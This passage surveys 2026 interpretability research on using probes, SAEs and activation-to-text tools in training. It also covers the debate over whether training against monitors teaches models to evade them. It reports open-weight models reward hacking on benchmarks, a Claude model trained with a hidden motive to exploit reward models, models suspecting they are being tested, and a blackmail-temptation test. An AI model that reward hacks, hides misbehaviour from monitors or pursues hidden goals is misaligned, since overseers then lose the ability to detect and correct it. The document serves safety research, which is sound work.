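Optimising an imperfect proxy can improve results on the true goal at first and then worsen them, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises theoretical work in which steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by an improvement are also possible. For example, a proxy that equals the goal plus a constant ranks every answer correctly, so selecting on it does no harm.

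However, when researchers have measured the goal throughout optimisation, it has typically risen first and then fallen, or levelled off if something limited the optimisation. A possible exception is a language model trained for legal reasoning in *Better Call Reward* (2026). Its accuracy on 84 test questions was 50%, 44% and 33% at steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, while its proxy reward rose. If accuracy improved at all, it did so in the first few steps. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

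Interpretability penalties may follow any of these curves. Miller and colleagues, for example, would have concluded that an orthogonality penalty makes their SAE's edits less isolated if they had tried only a weak one, and more isolated if they had tried only the strongest. Comparing one penalised network with one unpenalised network gives a single point on the curve, so it can't show whether the second measure is still rising or has passed its peak. Finding the peak requires taking the second measure at several penalty weights and at several points during training. This is easy with an automated score but takes much more work with human ratings, which are usually more trustworthy.

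## Interpretability tools inside the training of large models

Reward models and rubrics score what a model writes. Some researchers now use a probe or an SAE to read the model's activations and take a training signal from those instead. This creates an extra risk, because researchers also hope to use such tools to check whether a finished model is safe, and a tool may no longer be reliable for that after it has served as a training target.

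### Choosing what a model learns from an example

Goodfire's February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, sets out the most ambitious plan of this kind. The interpretability company wants to inspect what each training example would teach a model and then choose which parts the model learns, an approach it calls intentional design.

For example, a model that trains on maths answers written in pirate-speak gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses an SAE to break down the gradient, which describes how training would push the model's activations. Latent $i$ gets the score

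$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g}_t),$$

where $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient in the residual stream at token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. The score is far from zero if the latent is active and the gradient points along its direction or against it. In the pirate example, the affected latents also include one for encouraging language and one for phrases that begin with "So", which nobody meant to teach. With such a list, a person could ask for the maths without the pirate style. Goodfire imagines that a language model with a written constitution could eventually make these choices for every training example.

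Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the style still lowers the training loss and the model learns it another way. Goodfire reports that it has other ways to modify the gradient that training has not bypassed so far, and describes the principle as "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients). The essay names related methods but gives no algorithm or measurements, so this claim is hard to assess.

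The plan also relies on automated labels to identify the pirate latents, but feature absorption could make those labels misleading. If a latent for the word "matey" contained part of the pirate direction, rejecting only the latents labelled "pirate speech" would let some of the style through.

### Features as Rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire tested whether using probes as the reward in reinforcement learning would make the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model hallucinate less, meaning make fewer false factual claims.

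The model writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe marks the claims that can be checked, and a second estimates the chance that each is false. When the second probe flags a claim as likely false, the model gets the claim again in a separate context and maintains, retracts or corrects it. A third probe estimates whether a retraction has resolved the problem, and a fourth does the same for corrections. All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, which used web search to check the facts.

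The reward for a retraction or correction is

$$R = \text{legibility} \times \text{substantiveness} \times \text{probe score}.$$

The original Gemma model judges the first two factors by reading the text. Because the three factors are multiplied, a response that scores 0.9 with the probe but only 0.1 for legibility earns at most 0.09. The probe reads activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the response, so the model in training can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing its activations alone.

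Training ran for 360 steps. At test time, the model produced 32 responses to each suspicious claim, and the probes chose the best. Hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model:

| Source of the fall | Share of original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinates less by itself | 10% |
| Corrections left in the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35% |
| The model corrects or retracts false claims | 13% |

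Only the first row describes the trained model without the probes. The original model already achieved a fall of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and with its corrections left in the answer. The headline figure therefore measures the effect of the whole system, including training.

The probes seem to extract information that the model can't easily express in text. Prasad and colleagues selected the best of 256 Gemma responses using either the probes or Gemma's own written grades, and the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the written grades. The probes were also cheaper, at about $3,800 for the first 300 steps of rewards, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

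### Whether the probes still worked

To check whether training had damaged the reward probes, Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model's activations and again used them to choose among 32 responses. The chosen responses resolved the false claims about as often as when the probes ran on the frozen model's activations. The probes could therefore still rank good responses above bad ones, at least in the one training run the researchers checked.

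They also checked whether the model had reduced its hallucinations without becoming more accurate. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not just become more cautious. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, and the largest drop was two points.

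The reward did not use the probes that detect false claims. In the main setting, 85% of the claims they flagged on the trained model were false, but the probes caught only 56% of all false claims. These figures alone don't show whether training made detection harder.

The weakest part of the evidence is its dependence on Gemini, which used the same prompts and tools to label the training data and grade the results. Any systematic error in its labels could raise both the reward and the measured success. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand to reduce this risk. They conclude that, in this case, learning to be accurate was easier for the model than fooling the probe, but accept that more optimisation might change this.

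### The case for keeping the tools out of training

In some experiments, training against a monitor has produced models that misbehave in ways the monitor no longer detects. Goodfire accepts that naive versions of this approach have this problem. Some people in AI safety call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique".

The critics' best argument is that training on a model's activations leaves developers with nothing else to check it with. If developers train on a model's behaviour, they can still read its written reasoning for signs that the good behaviour is a pretence. If they train on the reasoning as well, they can still examine the activations. Suppose a monitor that reads activations flags 80 of a model's 100 dishonest answers, and after the model is trained with the monitor, it flags only 20. The model may now give 25 dishonest answers, of which the monitor still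 catches 80%, or it may still give 100, of which the monitor catches 20%. Developers would need some other tool to tell these cases apart, so critics want to reserve interpretability for testing and never use it in training.

They also worry that a laboratory that finds a useful training method will adopt it unless somebody has already shown that it does harm. They think the laboratory should first have to show that the method is safe. Some critics suspect that Goodfire's business depends on selling such methods to the leading laboratories. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, which makes the concern less hypothetical. But it also reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata, whose recent essay is about understanding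 neurons, not training on them.

### The case for doing the research

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, defended the research in February 2026. He argued that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, that most people accept this for a model's outputs, and that whether it is worse for internals is an empirical question. He also suggested that training on internals might let developers specify things that training on outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it thought somebody was watching.

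Nanda also doubts that a single experiment could ruin interpretability as a whole. If training breaks a linear probe, a nonlinear probe or a quite different tool may still work. It is also unclear whether interpretability is useful as a final test, since Nanda wouldn't trust any existing lie detector. It could be a mistake to give up a promising method to protect a test that may never work.

Nanda addressed the risk that laboratories would adopt the methods too early by arguing that changing their highly optimised training systems would be a major nuisance. This was the least convincing part of the defence. Others replied that adding a probe's output to the reward would take a few days, and Nanda agreed that this change would be only fairly annoying.

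### How the tool's output enters training

A third position is that the danger depends on what training does with the tool. Goodfire distinguishes penalising a detected thought from choosing which parts of a gradient to apply, and Nanda agrees that such differences matter. Nanda reasons that gradient descent usually takes the easiest route. A model trained on insecure code, for example, could learn just to write insecure code, or it could develop a generally malicious character that also writes insecure code. Both fit the data, so an intervention against the malicious character only has to make that option slightly less attractive. But if the model can't do well on the training data without what the intervention blocks, training will keep changing the model until it gets around the intervention.

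By this argument, the pirate example is a hard case because the training text is in pirate-speak, and a model can't predict it well without learning the style. This fits Goodfire's report that deleting the pirate directions fails.

Nanda is most concerned about probes that researchers retrain regularly during training, because training can then make the model harder for any probe to read, not just one particular probe. Nanda guesses that using a probe only as a reward is safer than passing gradients through it. One critic guesses that it is worse, because the damage would be more likely to spread to other probes, but neither has offered measurements.

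Goodfire's later *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a much lighter use of interpretability tools, in which probes look for reward hacking, or getting a high reward by cheating at the task. Three open-weight models cheated in 50–96% of attempts across three benchmarks. Goodfire found a direction in the activations that accompanied the cheating. One of the texts that activated it most strongly was a passage about computers built to do well on speed tests, which mentions Goodhart's law. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause a run or to find broken tasks and repair them before training continues, which gives the model no direct reward for a low probe score. Goodfire is still researching whether such probes can also stop models from learning to cheat.

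### Evidence that would settle the dispute

An experiment could settle much of this if researchers knew the true rate of misbehaviour. They would train matched models with and without the tool and measure how often each misbehaves. They would then measure what share of those cases three tools detect: the one used in training, a new one of the same type, and one of a different type. If misbehaviour fell and all three tools still detected the same share, the critics' main fear would be unfounded for that method. If only the first tool got worse, developers could train with one tool and test with another. If all three got worse, the critics would be right.

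Hallucination is convenient to study in such an experiment because anyone can look up the facts, but that is also why a held-out tool matters least there. An experiment on planted deception, where researchers know the truth and can test whether the tools detect it, would be more relevant to the critics' concern. The optimisation would also need to run well beyond 360 steps, since a proxy can look safe early on and fail later, as reward models do.

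Goodfire proposes using separate tools for training and testing. Tools used in training must need little compute, while tests before release can use slower tools that need more. Goodfire also notes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent features, so training that makes one tool fail might make several fail. It hopes that more flexible tools, such as language models that take activations as input, will be different enough to avoid this problem.

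### Tools that translate activations into text

Interpretability tools have become central at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that its interpretability team now focuses on work that should help with safety within about 18 months, instead of trying to explain networks completely. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

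Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the best-documented of these tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ into a passage of text $z$, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training minimises

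$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{reconstructor}(z) \rVert^2.$$

This is the same reconstruction error that SAEs use, with a passage of text in place of a list of latents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses it because nobody can grade the text directly. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, but a computer can measure how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.

The formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser's output degenerated into garbled text while explained variance rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point. Explained variance typically rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

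As this proxy improved, the descriptions became more informative, but their writing quality declined steadily and the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a logarithm from the reward gave much better writing at the same explained variance, so explained variance alone doesn't determine how readable the descriptions are.

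### Testing whether the descriptions are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways that the training did not reward:

- In five tasks, they knew what information an activation should contain and checked whether the descriptions revealed it. Performance generally improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task with Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 83% to 86%.
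- They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words and not in a private code.
- They deleted individual claims. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.
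- They edited a description of the model's plan for a rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and changing related words to match. When they steered the model with the resulting change in activations, it switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check than claims about the input, which can be compared with the text. To test claims about thinking, the researchers studied whether a model suspects that it is being tested. They varied things that should affect this suspicion, for example by making test prompts more realistic, and the descriptions generally changed in the expected direction. Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. However, in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions indicated suspicion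 less often than the model's own written reasoning did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. They therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions rather than to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

In the most practical test, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a Claude model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. But the NLA began as a copy of that Claude model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. A description that mentions the study could draw on that knowledge as well as on the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor who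 wants a lead, but it makes the result weaker evidence that NLAs report faithfully what an activation contains.

Other activation-to-text tools use different proxies. *LatentQA* trains a language model on activations paired with questions and their known or assumed answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question could change the scores of a question-answering tool of this type by about 10%. A question can also suggest a plausible answer, a hint that an NLA doesn't get.

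In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a model to write text that strongly activates a given direction. Feng's tool activated 89% of SAE latents it had not seen in training. The proxy is the cosine similarity between the direction and the activations the text produces, which anyone can check by running the original model on the text. This check is more direct than rebuilding an activation from a description, but it confirms only that the text activates the direction, and a person still has to work out what the examples have in common.

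NLAs generate hundreds of tokens for each activation. In May 2026, Anthropic considered this too computationally intensive for large-scale monitoring during training. The compute required was therefore helping to keep NLAs on the testing side of the divide that Goodfire proposes, and versions that need less compute would be easier to use as a reward.

### Judging interpretability by proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Because it lacks a good score for interpretability, the team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks with measurable results that stand in for a larger safety problem. One example would be finding the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model.

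Some projects start from such a task, while others start from curiosity but have a time limit and end with a proxy task that checks whether the findings are useful. The team also tries simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops something more complex only if these fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the change as a way to make progress on important safety problems in today's models.

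A proxy task has an advantage over L0 or an auto-interpretability score because a tool that produces neat but useless descriptions should fail it. Goodfire makes a similar argument for intentional design, which it judges by whether interpretability tools can make training produce the desired result.

But a proxy task can also fail to serve its purpose. Success at changing a model's behaviour doesn't prove that anyone understood the model, just as Yan and colleagues' decorrelation penalty improved preference training without evidence that it made neurons easier to interpret. This failure is also likely if researchers keep improving their tools on the same task, since the resulting methods may exploit its peculiarities.

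The auditing test shows how this could happen. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents access to the model's pretraining data, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the fictitious study almost immediately. They did well without an interpretability tool, and adding an NLA did not improve their results. Comparing each tool with a simple baseline, as the DeepMind team recommends, would show that this version of the task mostly measures how well agents search. A laboratory that looked only at the success rate might keep the search tool and drop the NLA, even though searching the data would not help agents find a motive that did not come from a particular document.
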